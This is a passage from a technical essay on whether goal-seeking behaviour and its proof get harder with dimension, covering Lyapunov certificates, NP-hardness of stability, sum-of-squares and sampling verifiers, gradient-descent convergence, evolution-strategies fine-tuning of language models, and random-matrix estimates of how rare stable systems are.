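where b is the dimension of the largest part. If b = 2 and ε = 0.1, and we ignore constant factors, four dimensions take 6,400 neurons instead of 10,000. Fifty dimensions take 12.5 million instead of 10^50. The growth is still exponential in b, so the size of the largest tightly connected part matters much more than the size of the whole.

If some linear change of coordinates separates the parts, the network's first layer can learn it, so the user does not need to identify the parts and only has to supply an upper limit on b. A longer paper from the same year, *Computing Lyapunov functions using deep neural networks* (Grüne, 2020), reports that this worked on a ten-dimensional system of five weakly coupled pairs of variables, which Grüne had scrambled with a random matrix. A network with 2,671 parameters learned a function from 400,000 random states in 266 seconds on a laptop.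 The function decreased along three simulated trajectories, as a Lyapunov function should.

An easier two-dimensional example shows how much the freedom to choose V matters. Training failed when Grüne required V to fall at an exact rate, but succeeded in under a minute when V could fall at that rate or faster. The sum-shaped functions that are easy to store don't necessarily fall at any particular rate, so requiring an exact one can exclude all of them.

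These results concern finding and storing V, and the theory guarantees only an approximation to a Lyapunov function. The proof of progress depends on the slope of V, and an error bound of ε on V does not by itself bound the error in its slope. Grüne writes that the learned functions seem to be valid except very close to the target, but that it is unclear how to verify this rigorously in high dimensions.

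Later work uses the same kind of structure for control. Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, train controllers and certificates for groups of robots and lines of vehicles. Each certificate involves only nearby members of the group and can be reused in another system whose parts have the same structure. For planners, Grüne, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025), in *Convexity and strict convexity for compositional neural networks in high-dimensional optimal control*, build on a 2022 theorem by Kang and Gong, which gives conditions under which a network of less than exponential size can approximate the best actions. The theorem mainly requires the rule of motion and the cost to be built from functions of a few variables each, but it also requires the cost to be strictly convex in the actions. Grüne and colleagues prove that when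 the cost is only convex, a network can still come close to the lowest cost, though its actions may differ from the best ones.

### A puzzle disguised as a stability problem

Without such structure, the exponential growth may be unavoidable in the worst case. In *On the Difficulty of Deciding Asymptotic Stability of Cubic Homogeneous Vector Fields*, Ahmadi (2011) considered systems in which every term of the rule has degree three, such as x₁³ or x₁x₂², and proved that deciding whether the origin is asymptotically stable is NP-hard. This means it is at least as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can always give the right answer in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The problem is also strongly NP-hard, which means it stays hard even if all the coefficients are small.

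The proof turns a logic puzzle into a dynamical system. The puzzle has n variables that can be true or false, and a list of clauses with three entries each. A solution makes exactly one entry in every clause true. There are 2^n assignments to try. Suppose the only clause is that exactly one of x₁, x₂ and x₃ is true. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the solutions are the points where

p = x₁²(1 − x₁)² + x₂²(1 − x₂)² + x₃²(1 − x₃)² + (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1)²

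equals zero. The first three terms vanish only if every variable is 0 or 1, and the last only if exactly one of them is 1. Ahmadi then adds one more variable, which makes it possible to give every term degree four. Call the result V, and let the system follow its steepest descent:

dz/dt = −∇V(z)

If the puzzle has no solution, V is positive everywhere except at the origin, and every trajectory approaches the origin. If it has a solution, V is also zero along a line through the origin, and every state on that line is an equilibrium. The example has a solution, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = x₃ = 0, so its origin is not asymptotically stable. Deciding whether the origin is asymptotically stable therefore also decides whether the puzzle has a solution.

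All the systems in this proof are optimizers by the strictest definition, because each follows the exact steepest descent of a loss that we know in advance. The squared distance from the origin changes at the rate −8V, so no trajectory escapes to infinity, and V is zero at every equilibrium. By LaSalle's principle, the systems therefore always succeed in bringing V toward its minimum of zero, whether or not the puzzle has a solution. The hard part is determining whether the origin is the only place a trajectory can end up.

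The difficulty is in verifying a certificate, not finding one. If the origin is asymptotically stable, V is a Lyapunov function, and so is the squared distance from the origin. Confirming this requires showing that V is positive everywhere except at the origin, which amounts to showing that the puzzle has no solution.

Ahmadi and Parrilo extend the result to other questions, including whether all trajectories stay bounded and whether any controller can stabilize a given system. In one of their examples, the rule is dz/dt = −z, so every state moves straight toward the origin. It is still NP-hard to decide whether trajectories can leave the set where a given polynomial of degree four is at most 1, entirely because of the set's shape.

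NP-hardness concerns the worst case. Ahmadi and Parrilo point out that it implies only that hard cases exist once there are enough variables. Hardness proofs often don't provide an example or show that hard cases occur at practical sizes. NP-hardness therefore does not imply that a typical fifty-dimensional system is hard to certify, let alone one designed to be stable.

### Searching among polynomials

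For a system with a polynomial rule, it is natural to look for a polynomial V. Even in two dimensions there may not be one. Ahmadi and Parrilo, in joint work with Miroslav Krstic, give the example

dx/dt = −x + xy

dy/dt = −y

Every trajectory approaches the origin, and the function ln(1 + x²) + y² is a Lyapunov function. But x can first grow very large. From x = 1 and y = 20, it reaches about 8.9 million before it falls. The height of this peak grows exponentially with the starting value of y, so no polynomial can always be larger at the start than at the peak, as a Lyapunov function must be. The problem arises only far from the origin. Ahmadi and Parrilo cite a theorem by Peet that a polynomial Lyapunov function exists on any closed and bounded region if convergence near the origin is exponential.

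A polynomial V may also need a very high degree. Ahmadi proved that no fixed degree is enough for all stable cubic systems in two variables, so some of the difficulty of finding a certificate does not come from dimension.

Even for a fixed degree, checking whether a polynomial is nonnegative is NP-hard from degree four upward. The usual workaround is to require V and −dV/dt to be sums of squares, since a sum of squares cannot be negative. For example, the marble's W = x² + 0.5xv + v² equals (x + 0.25v)² + 0.9375v². A computer can search for such a V by semidefinite programming, a kind of matrix optimization with efficient algorithms.

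For a cubic system in d variables and a V of degree 2r, Ahmadi and Parrilo give the size of this search, meaning the number of rows in the main matrix, as roughly the binomial coefficient C(d + r, r + 1).

| Method | 4 dimensions | 50 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, ten intervals per axis | 10,000 cells | 10^50 cells |
| Sum of squares, V of degree 2 | 10 rows | 1,275 rows |
| Sum of squares, V of degree 4 | 20 rows | 22,100 rows |
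| Sum of squares, V of degree 6 | 35 rows | 292,825 rows |
| Sum of squares, V of degree 2d | 56 rows | about 10^29 rows |

At a fixed degree, the size is polynomial in d but can still be impractical. A symmetric matrix with 22,100 rows, for example, has about 244 million distinct entries. If the required degree grows in proportion to d, the size becomes exponential again. Ahmadi and Parrilo conclude from the hardness result that we should not expect a low degree to always be enough.

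A failed search does not show that a system is unstable. Ahmadi and Parrilo give an example of a system that has a polynomial Lyapunov function of a certain degree, although no function of that degree meets the sum-of-squares conditions. They also prove that if such a system's terms all have the same degree, a Lyapunov function of some higher degree will meet the conditions.

### How far current methods reach

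Rigorous checks of general nonlinear systems still work mainly in low dimensions. Wei and colleagues trained small neural networks as controllers and Lyapunov functions, then verified them with their box-splitting program on a graphics card. Checking that V falls took 0.7 seconds for a two-dimensional pendulum, 13 seconds for a four-dimensional cart balancing a pole, about eight minutes for a six-dimensional drone, and 9.5 hours for an eight-dimensional robot arm. These times are consistent with exponential growth, though the systems differ in more than dimension. Because the proofs also cover bounded disturbances, they guarantee only that the system gets close to the target and stays close.

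Another approach uses networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. Such a network divides the state space into regions with flat sides, and V is a linear function plus a constant within each region. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) lists all these regions in parallel and checks each one. The paper reports that its program lists them over 150 times faster than competing tools, and proves that verifying a Lyapunov function of this kind is co-NP-complete. A single state where V fails to fall is a short proof that the function is invalid, but no one knows how to give an equally short proof of validity for every valid function. Faster hardware and software therefore let these methods handle larger problems, but they don't remove the worst-case difficulty.

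*LLM2Cert* (2026) uses language models to help find certificates, then verifies them with automatic solvers and the proof checker Lean. Its test problems include high-dimensional systems because most standard test problems have few dimensions, and nearly all the high-dimensional ones are polynomial.

The method that handled the most dimensions gives up rigorous proof. In *SCORE*, Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa (2026) compared five methods on systems of increasing size, with a limit of ten minutes per task. Two methods that combine neural networks with logic solvers reached two dimensions, a third reached ten, and sum-of-squares search reached 20. Their own method, SCORE, reached 500, at a nominal confidence level of 99.99%.

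SCORE estimates the highest value that dV/dt takes in a region. It starts from many random states and moves each one toward higher values of dV/dt, with some random noise. It then divides the results into groups, keeps the highest value from each, and fits a statistical distribution to these maxima. Under the method's assumptions, this distribution has a finite upper end equal to the true maximum. If the upper confidence limit for that maximum is below zero, SCORE accepts V. The region excludes a small area around the target, and that area needs a separate proof.

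This proves less than a rigorous check, because the 99.99% figure holds only if its assumptions do. One assumption is that the samples have explored the region well enough to represent the long-run behavior of the search. Zanotta and colleagues acknowledge that a finite number of runs cannot generally confirm this, and call the result a "conditional statistical certificate". Suppose V rises only inside a small cube in a fifty-dimensional space, with sides one-tenth as long as the whole range. The cube takes up 10^−50 of the volume, so random starts will almost certainly miss it, and the search will find it only if the values of dV/dt outside the cube guide it there. The system's trajectories might still pass through the cube regularly, because they do not visit states at random.

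The 500-dimensional system was also linear. An ordinary computer could determine whether it is stable in seconds by solving one matrix equation with 125,250 unknowns. The test shows that the sampling method can handle 500 dimensions, but not that it can certify a nonlinear system of that size. It also shows that the other methods' low limits came from how they represent and check V, since a much shorter proof was available.

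On a two-dimensional oscillator, sum-of-squares search, which gives a rigorous proof, certified 95% of the true basin of attraction. With the same V, SCORE certified 83% at 99% confidence. SCORE certified 37% with the simpler kind of function that Zanotta and colleagues used in 500 dimensions, so the quality of V mattered more here than the statistical step.

### Progress without a proof

All these difficulties are in proving steady progress, and a system can make steady progress even if nobody can prove it. For example, Ahmadi's method can turn a logic puzzle with 1,000 variables into a cubic system. If the puzzle has no solution, every trajectory approaches the origin and V decreases the whole way, even if nobody ever rules out the roughly 10^301 possible assignments.

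Some systems may have no proof of stability or instability. The mathematician Vladimir Arnold asked whether any algorithm, however slow, can decide stability for all polynomial systems, and conjectured that none can. Ahmadi and Parrilo knew of no answer in 2013. They report that da Costa and Doria proved that no such algorithm exists for a wider class of systems, whose rules may include sines, exponentials and absolute values. It follows that, for any fixed set of true axioms, some of these systems have no proof either way, even though each is either stable or not. If they all had such proofs, a computer could decide every case by working through all possible proofs in order.

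## Does progress itself get slower with dimension?

Progress can be slow even when the proof of it is short. Researchers in optimization theory measure speed by counting the steps a method needs to get close to its goal, or the queries it makes, meaning the points where it looks up the value or slope of the loss. This count grows exponentially with the dimension d in some problems and does not depend on d in others.

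### Gradient descent on a convex loss

Suppose the loss f is convex, which means that the straight line between any two points of its graph never runs below the graph. Let L be its greatest curvature and R the distance from the start to a minimum x*. Gradient descent with step size 1/L follows the rule

x_next = x − (1/L)∇f(x)

and after k steps it satisfies

f(x_k) − f(x*) ≤ LR²/(2k)

The proof needs two facts. Because the curvature is at most L, each step lowers the loss by at least |∇f(x)|²/(2L). Because f is convex, f(x) − f(x*) is at most ∇f(x) · (x − x*). Combining them and rearranging gives

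f(x_next) − f(x*) ≤ (L/2)(|x − x*|² − |x_next − x*|²)

When we add this up over k steps, all the distances cancel except the first and last, so the k gaps on the left total at most LR²/2. The loss never rises, so the last gap is the smallest and is at most the average.

*Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) proves the bound in this way for any step size up to 1/L. The bound does not involve the dimension. If L and R are both 1, 50 steps bring the loss within 0.01 of its minimum, whether there are two variables or two billion. *A Proof of the Exact Convergence Rate of Gradient Descent* (Kim, 2024) establishes the best possible constant. For step size 1/L, the exact worst case is LR²/(4k + 2), about half the bound above. A one-variable loss shaped like a V with a rounded tip reaches this value, so adding dimensions cannot make the worst case worse.

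Dimension can still affect the bound through R. If every coordinate starts 1 away from its best value, R² equals d, so the bound grows in proportion to d. Each step also takes more computation because the gradient has d components, but neither effect is exponential in d.

The first fact holds even for non-convex losses, as long as their curvature stays between −L and L. A single condition on the step size therefore guarantees, in any number of dimensions, that the loss decreases at every step until the slope is zero.

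### The condition number sets the speed

The loss ½(50x₁² + x₂²) has curvature 50 in one direction and 1 in the other, so its condition number κ, the ratio of the two, is 50. To avoid overshooting in the steep direction, the step size can be at most about 1/50. A step of that size brings x₁ to zero immediately but shrinks x₂ by only 2%, so x₂ takes 228 steps to reach 1% of its starting value. If we add a million more coordinates with curvatures between 1 and 50, 228 steps are still enough, because each new coordinate shrinks at least as fast as x₂. If all the curvatures were equal, a single step would reach the minimum.

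For strongly convex losses in general, the *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* (2023) proves that each step multiplies the squared distance from the minimum by at most 1 − 1/κ. One of its proofs treats the step as a contracting map. With κ = 50, the bound guarantees that the distance is at most 1% of its starting value after 456 steps, again for every d.

Some systems do become worse conditioned as they grow. One example is a row of d weights joined by identical springs, with the two end weights also attached to walls. The condition number κ of the energy is about 48 for ten weights and about 4,100 for a hundred. It grows roughly as d² because each weight responds only to its neighbors. Nesterov (2012), in *Lecture 1*, uses a similar chain to prove a limit on gradient methods. If every variable starts at zero and only the first is pulled directly, k steps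 can move only the first k variables. Momentum reduces the number of steps from order κ to order √κ, or from d² to d for the springs.

### A small hidden dip

Finding the lowest point of an arbitrary function, by contrast, can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with d. Carmon, Duchi and colleagues (2017), in *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I*, credit the proof to a 1983 book by Nemirovski and Yudin.

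Fawzi (2019), in *Topics in Convex Optimisation*, gives a short proof of the simplest version. Suppose f is defined on a cube with sides of length 1 and changes by at most h when no coordinate changes by more than h. We want a point whose value is within 1/30 of the minimum. We divide each axis into ten intervals, which makes 10^d boxes, and run any method on the function that is zero everywhere. If the method makes fewer than 10^d − 1 queries, at least one box contains neither a query nor the method's final answer. We then change the function by adding a dip in that box, zero at its walls and 0.05 deep at its center. Every query still returns zero, so the method gives the same final answer, where the function's value is now 0.05 above the minimum.

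A method that works for every such function therefore needs at least 99 queries in two dimensions and about 10^50 in fifty. Fawzi also shows that grid search needs at most 17^d queries in d dimensions, so no such method can do much better than exhaustive search.

Giving the method access to slopes does not solve the problem, because the function can be flat around a dip. Carmon and colleagues report that even if the first p derivatives all change at a limited rate, and the method sees every derivative at each point, the number of queries needed for accuracy ε grows at least as (1/ε)^(d/p). In *Sampling Can Be Faster Than Optimization*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2018) prove an exponential lower bound on the number of queries even for smooth functions that are bowl-shaped everywhere outside one ball. They fill that ball with exponentially many smaller balls and hide the minimum in one of them.

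It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Malherbe and Vayatis (2017), in *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions*, remark that the functions behind such bounds are nearly flat except for a spike and are of little practical interest. Their search method, LIPO, uses the limit on slope to skip points that cannot beat the best value so far. On functions with a sharp peak, its error falls almost exponentially with the number of queries. But the guarantee also contains the term (2√d)^d, which is enormous in high dimensions. Serré, Beja-Battais and colleagues (2024), in *LIPO+*, prove that methods of this family soon become little better than random search as d grows. A limit on slope alone seems to provide too little structure for efficient search in high dimensions.

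Changing the goal from finding the minimum to sampling points with a preference for low values can help more than changing the method. For the functions that Ma and colleagues studied, such sampling takes a number of steps roughly proportional to d, provided the region that is not bowl-shaped stays small enough. A sampler can miss a tiny dip and still be accurate because the dip holds very little of the total probability. If the preference for low values is made strong enough for samples to land in the dip, the number of steps becomes exponential in d again.

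### Flat spots and saddle points

For a loss that isn't convex, a more modest goal is to reach a near-stationary point, where the slope is at most some small ε. While the slope is above ε, each step of gradient descent lowers the loss by at least ε²/(2L). If the loss starts at most Δ above its lowest value, there can be at most 2LΔ/ε² such steps. With L = Δ = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is at most 200 steps in any dimension. Carmon and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor for all such losses, even with access to all derivatives.

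The goal is weak, though. In the function with the hidden dip, nearly every starting point is already stationary. Gradient descent's freedom to stop wherever the slope leads also matters. *Recent Theoretical Advances in Non-Convex Optimization* (Danilova, Dvurechensky and colleagues, 2020) describes a lower bound that is exponential in d when the near-stationary point must lie within a fixed box.

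A stationary point may be a saddle point, where the loss curves upward in some directions and downward in others. The method in *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently* (Jin, Ge and colleagues, 2017) adds a small random kick whenever the slope becomes small. Suppose the loss curves downward in just one direction, and each step multiplies the distance from the saddle in that direction by 1.1. In d dimensions, a random kick of length r typically moves the state only about r/√d in that direction. Growing from r/√d to r takes about 24 steps if d is 100, 72 if d is a million, and 109 if d is a billion. The kick moves the state less in the downward-curving direction as d grows, but exponential growth quickly makes up the difference.

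Jin and colleagues prove that, if the curvature does not change too abruptly, the number of steps grows no faster than log⁴(d)/ε². An earlier analysis had required at least d⁴. They show that the states from which gradient descent would stay stuck form a thin band, and a random kick is very unlikely to land in it. *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2019) extends the result to noisy estimates of the gradient. The kicks are necessary because plain gradient descent takes exponentially long on some ordinary-looking losses, as Du, Lee and colleagues found in *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (2017).

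If every saddle has a downward direction, this procedure leads to a local minimum. That is good enough for problems in which every local minimum is also a global one. Jin and colleagues list several such problems, including filling in the missing entries of a matrix.

### The geometry of a random step

Without gradients, a method can try a random step and check whether the loss falls. Let c be the cosine of the angle between the step and the direction of steepest descent. In d dimensions, the squared cosines between the step and any d perpendicular axes add up to 1. All directions are equally likely, so c² averages 1/d and c is typically about 1/√d in size, which is 0.1 for a hundred dimensions and 0.001 for a million. Since c is positive half the time, a very small random step lowers the loss half the time, but typically by only about 1/√d as much as a step of the same length straight downhill.

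Curvature makes longer random steps less likely to improve the loss. In the round bowl ½|x|² with d = 10,000 dimensions, at a distance of 1 from the bottom, a random step of length 0.001 improves the loss 48% of the time, one of length 0.02 does so 16% of the time, and one of length 0.1 does so about once in 3.5 million tries. The best length is about 0.012. A search that keeps only the improvements and rescales its steps as it goes needs roughly 3.4d tries, or 34,000 here, to halve its distance from the bottom. Measuring the slope along each axis would take 10,001 evaluations, after which one gradient step reaches the bottom.

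Going without gradients therefore slows progress by a factor polynomial in the dimension, at least for convex losses. *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (2013) considers losses with random noise, where a method can compare two points under the same noise. On the order of d/ε² rounds are necessary and sufficient, d times as many as with full gradients. If the method sees only one point at a time, the number of rounds needed grows at least as d².

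| Goal | Information at each query | Growth with d |
|---|---|---|
| Near-minimum of a convex loss | Gradient | None |
| Near-stationary point of a smooth loss | Gradient | None |
| Escape from saddle points | Gradient, plus random kicks | At most log⁴(d) |
| Near-minimum of a noisy convex loss | Two values | Proportional to d |
| Global minimum of an arbitrary smooth function | Value and derivatives | Exponential |

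The dimension d matters much less than whether the method has gradients and whether following them downhill leads to the goal. On a convex loss, working without gradients is slower by a factor of d. If the loss isn't convex, the time needed to find a global minimum can grow exponentially with d, even with gradients. The exponential claim by Hägele and colleagues is therefore right about finding the best state of a system about which almost nothing is known, but wrong about steadily lowering a smooth loss whose gradient is available.

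### How many dimensions matter in a neural network?

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) reports fine-tuning language models with billions of parameters (training them further for a particular task) using groups of only 30 random perturbations and no gradients. This is surprising because random search would be expected to fail with so many parameters.

In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) trained the seven-billion-parameter model Qwen 2.5 7B on small Sudoku puzzles and an arithmetic game. For much of the training, all 30 perturbed models did worse than the model they came from, but that model kept improving. The round bowl gives a simple explanation. A random step of length 0.1 raises the loss by 0.005 because of curvature, and the slope changes this by only about 0.001 either way. Nearly every step therefore raises the loss, but the steps that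 raise it less still point slightly downhill.

The method averages the perturbations, giving positive weight to those that scored above the group's mean and negative weight to those below. In a simplified model of the loss, Dailey and colleagues show that averaging N perturbations preserves the movement along the gradient and divides the sideways movement by √N. With 30 perturbations and seven billion parameters, the update still moves about 15,000 times as far sideways as along the gradient. In the Sudoku runs, larger groups brought little further improvement.

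Sideways movement does little harm if the loss is almost flat in most directions. In the model, its cost depends on the sum of the curvatures, and a flat direction adds nothing to that sum. One measure of effective dimension is therefore

(sum of curvatures)² / (sum of squared curvatures)

The effective dimension is 10,000 if 10,000 directions all have the same curvature, but about 4 if one has curvature 100 and the other 9,999 have curvature 0.01. Liang, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* that fine-tuning resembles the second case, with a few strongly curved directions accounting for most of the improvement. Cognizant's summary of this work, *Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), adds that larger models have a lower effective dimension. If that holds generally, adding parameters can make this kind of optimization easier.

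A second measure, intrinsic dimension, is the smallest number of adjustable parameters that reaches a chosen level of performance when everything else stays fixed. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found that it was very low for common pretrained models. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, used reinforcement learning to raise a Qwen model's score on grade-school math problems from 76% to 91% by training 13 parameters, and to 95% by training 120. Across six math tests, some much harder, training 13 parameters gave about two-thirds of the average gain from training all 7.6 billion, and training 196 gave 87%.

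These numbers apply to a task given to an already trained model, not to the model as a whole. The 13 parameters act along directions computed from the existing weights, and producing those weights took training in all the dimensions. Morris and colleagues also note that Qwen may have seen similar problems before, and that Llama models needed more parameters. When the model learned from worked solutions instead of rewards, 13 parameters brought it only to 83%, and matching the results of reinforcement learning took updates 100 to 1,000 times larger.

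Ignoring the remaining dimensions is also not always safe. Ouyang, Chi and colleagues (2026) argue in *ENGINE* that gradient-free fine-tuning within a small subspace loses important information and performs worse, so their method alternates between the subspace and the full space. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) warns that fine-tuning can damage a model's safety training. A random update to the parameters would almost certainly miss any small set of directions on which safe behavior depends, but real fine-tuning systematically violates this prediction because its updates are not random.

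## How rare are goal-seeking systems among all high-dimensional systems?

Hägele and colleagues also claim that the optimizers of a fixed loss have measure zero among all dynamical systems. This is true if an optimizer has to follow the steepest descent of its loss exactly, but false if the loss only has to fall everywhere outside a small neighborhood of the target. Optimizers can still be extremely rare under this looser definition.

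### Equalities and inequalities

A system that follows steepest descent in the ordinary metric has the rule F = −∇f. Its Jacobian consists of the second derivatives of f with a minus sign. The order of differentiation doesn't matter, so the entry in row i and column j equals the entry in row j and column i, and the matrix is symmetric. For a linear system dz/dt = Az, the Jacobian is A itself, and symmetry requires one equation for each pair of variables:

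A_ij = A_ji, which makes d(d − 1)/2 equations

Symmetry requires 45 equations to hold in ten dimensions and 4,950 in a hundred. Any one of these equations restricts the matrices to a set of measure zero, just as a line has no area. The marble in the trough doesn't meet the condition, because its matrix has 1 in one corner and −1 in the opposite one. Fyodorov and Khoruzhenko (2015), in *Nonlinear Analogue of the May-Wigner Instability Transition*, point out that model ecosystems generally don't meet it either. For instance, foxes and rabbits affect each other differently.

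More systems count as goal-seeking if the observer can choose the metric afterwards, because every system with a strict Lyapunov function follows steepest descent in some metric away from its equilibria. Choosing the loss f afterwards does not add any, because the equations do not involve f.

Now suppose a loss V, chosen in advance, only has to fall. Let K be a closed and bounded region of states with a small open ball around the target removed, and suppose ∇V · F is negative at every state in K. The proof that this property survives small changes takes three lines:

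1. Since K is closed and bounded, there are positive numbers m and G such that ∇V · F ≤ −m and |∇V| ≤ G throughout K.
2. Let H be any other rule that differs from F by less than m/G at every state in K.
3. Then ∇V · H = ∇V · F + ∇V · (H − F) < −m + G(m/G) = 0, so V also falls under H.

In a family of systems with finitely many parameters, every system that passes is therefore surrounded by a small ball of systems that also pass, and that ball has positive volume. The space of all continuous rules on K has no agreed measure, but a ball in it is still not negligible, provided that shifted copies and countable unions of negligible sets are also negligible. Countably many shifted copies of the ball cover the space, so if the ball were negligible, the whole space would be too.

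For the marble, W = x² + 0.5xv + v² falls at a rate of at least 0.375r² at a distance r from rest, and its gradient there has length at most 2.5r. W therefore still falls after any change to the marble's arrow shorter than 0.15r. Outside a ball of radius 0.1, this margin is at least 0.015.

The small ball around the target is necessary. If V must fall at every state except the target itself, the target has to be an exact equilibrium, which adds d equations, one for each component of F. The set of thermostats that settle within a hundredth of a degree of 20 has positive measure among all thermostats, while the subset that settles at exactly 20 has measure zero. Few people would say a thermostat stops pursuing its goal when its dial is off by a millionth of a degree, so the version with a tolerance seems closer to what "acting as an optimizer" means.

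### One in 44 trillion

Positive measure can still be very small. Suppose the entries of A are independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the goal is for the squared distance from the origin to fall at every state. That distance changes at the rate

d|z|²/dt = 2zᵀSz, where S = (A + Aᵀ)/2

The squared distance falls everywhere except at the origin if and only if all d eigenvalues of S, the symmetric part of A, are negative.

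In two dimensions, we can find the probability geometrically. Let S have a and c on its diagonal and b in the other two positions. Its eigenvalues are u ± √(w² + b²), where u = (a + c)/2 and w = (a − c)/2, so both are negative when −u is larger than √(w² + b²). The numbers u, w and b are independent and have the same variance, so the point (u, w, b) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The condition describes a cone whose sides make an angle of 45 degrees with its axis, which covers (1 − cos 45°)/2, or 14.6%, of all directions.

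For many dimensions, Dean and Majumdar (2006), in *Large Deviations of Extreme Eigenvalues of Random Matrices*, calculated that the probability falls roughly as

e^(−0.2747d²)

where 0.2747 is (ln 3)/4. For d = 10 this gives 1.2 × 10^−12. Chiani (2015), in *On the probability that all eigenvalues of Gaussian, Wishart, and double Wishart*, found a way to compute the exact values, and for d = 10 the answer is 2.3 × 10^−14, or about one in 44 trillion. The formula is about 50 times too high because it leaves out a term in the exponent that grows in proportion to d.

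| Dimensions | Inequalities | Formula | Exact probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.146 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.0 × 10^−3 | 1.4 × 10^−4 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.2 × 10^−12 | 2.3 × 10^−14 |
| 50 | 50 | 6.3 × 10^−299 | 2.4 × 10^−307 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.6 × 10^−1193 | 2.7 × 10^−1210 |

If the signs of the ten eigenvalues were independent coin flips, all ten would be negative about once in a thousand draws. But the signs aren't independent, because the eigenvalues of a random symmetric matrix tend to spread apart. Dean and Majumdar treat them as electric charges on a line, which repel each other while a spring-like force holds them near zero. Normally about half are positive. Forcing them all onto the negative side squeezes them together, and the energy this takes grows with the number of pairs, which is why d² appears in the exponent.

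These tiny probabilities come from very few conditions. Only one system in 44 trillion satisfies ten inequalities, and only one in about 10^1210 satisfies a hundred. An ordinary computer can check all hundred in a fraction of a second. Similarly, a small viability kernel can have a short description. The rarity of these systems therefore does not support the claim that the number of constraints grows exponentially.

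Requiring the squared distance to fall is stricter than requiring stability, which allows some other function to fall instead. A linear system is stable if all the eigenvalues of A have negative real parts. *Stability index of linear random dynamical systems* (2019) notes that, in random systems of this kind, having k eigenvalues with negative real parts is exactly as likely as having d − k, because replacing A with −A reverses every sign. In two dimensions, the determinant of A is negative half the time, because swapping the rows reverses its sign, and then one eigenvalue is positive and the other negative. By the symmetry between A and −A, the remaining half divides equally between stable and fully unstable systems. A quarter of all two-dimensional systems are therefore stable, compared with 14.6% for which the squared distance always falls.

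### The answer depends on the distribution

These probabilities assume that nothing pulls the system toward its target on average. In 1972 the ecologist Robert May studied random systems with such a pull:

dy/dt = −μy + Jy

Each variable returns to zero at the rate μ when left alone, and J contains random interactions with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. As Fyodorov and Khoruzhenko restate May's result, when d is large, the system is almost certainly stable if μ is above σ√d and almost certainly unstable if μ is below it. With μ = 1 and σ = 0.1, the threshold is at 100 dimensions. May's conclusion, that large ecosystems with random interactions tend to be unstable, started a long debate about which features of real ecosystems keep them stable.

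The squared distance falls everywhere if μ exceeds the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of J, which is typically about σ√(2d). With the same numbers, this holds up to about 50 dimensions. At 30 dimensions, nearly every such system has this property, whereas without the pull, Chiani's corrected formula gives a probability below 10^−112. The pull changes only the average of the diagonal entries.

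*Conditional Random Matrix Ensembles and the Stability of Dynamical Systems* (2015) makes this point in general. The probability of stability depends on the set of stable matrices and on the distribution the matrices are drawn from, including the means, variances and correlations of their entries. Even the d² in the exponent is a feature of one distribution rather than of high dimensions in general. *Extreme Value Statistics of Eigenvalues of Gaussian Random Matrices* (Dean and Majumdar, 2008) compares its result with earlier work on random landscapes, in which the probability that a randomly chosen flat point is a minimum falls only as e^(−ψd), for some constant ψ.

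### Random nonlinear systems

Linear systems have at most one isolated equilibrium, but nonlinear systems can have many. Fyodorov and Khoruzhenko extended May's model to

dx/dt = −μx + f(x)

where f is a smooth random vector field. They write f as the sum of a part that follows steepest descent on a random landscape and a part that circulates. Two numbers describe the system. The first, m, is the strength of the pull relative to the interactions, scaled so that May's threshold is at m = 1. The second, τ, is the share of the interactions' variance that comes from the landscape, so τ = 1 is pure steepest descent.

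Above the threshold, the system has on average one equilibrium. Below it, the average number grows exponentially with d, roughly as

e^(Σd), where Σ = (m² − 1)/2 − ln m

With m = 0.5 and d = 100, this is about 10^14 equilibria. Ben Arous, Fyodorov and Khoruzhenko (2020), in *Counting equilibria of large complex systems by instability index*, then calculated how many of them are stable. Dividing the average number of stable equilibria by the average total gives a share of about

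e^(−sd), where s = (1 + τ)(1 − m)²/(2τ)

If half the variance circulates (τ = 0.5), so few equilibria in the same example are stable that their average number is about 0.003, compared with about 900 under pure steepest descent. At most a few in a thousand systems with this much circulation would have a stable equilibrium. These figures leave out factors that grow more slowly than exponentially. If the interactions become strong enough, though, stable equilibria become exponentially numerous again, unless the landscape contributes nothing.

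A system without a stable equilibrium can still settle into a cycle or a chaotic attractor. A system that follows steepest descent exactly but has 900 places to stop may be unlikely to reach the one someone wants. In this model, belonging to the set of measure zero guarantees that a loss falls, but not that the system reaches the intended target.

Ispolatov, Doebeli and colleagues (2014), in *Chaos in high-dimensional dynamical systems*, followed the trajectories themselves. Their simplest systems have the form

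dx_i/dt = Σ b_ij x_j + Σ a_ijk x_j x_k − x_i³

The coefficients a and b are random, and the last term stops the state from escaping to infinity. For each dimension, they drew 50 sets of coefficients and ran each resulting system from four random starts. They also tested two kinds of system with cubic interactions, using 50 to 100 sets of coefficients and one start for each. To detect chaos, they measured the largest Lyapunov exponent, which is the average exponential rate at which nearby trajectories separate. Despite the name, it is not a Lyapunov function. A bounded trajectory with a positive exponent is chaotic.

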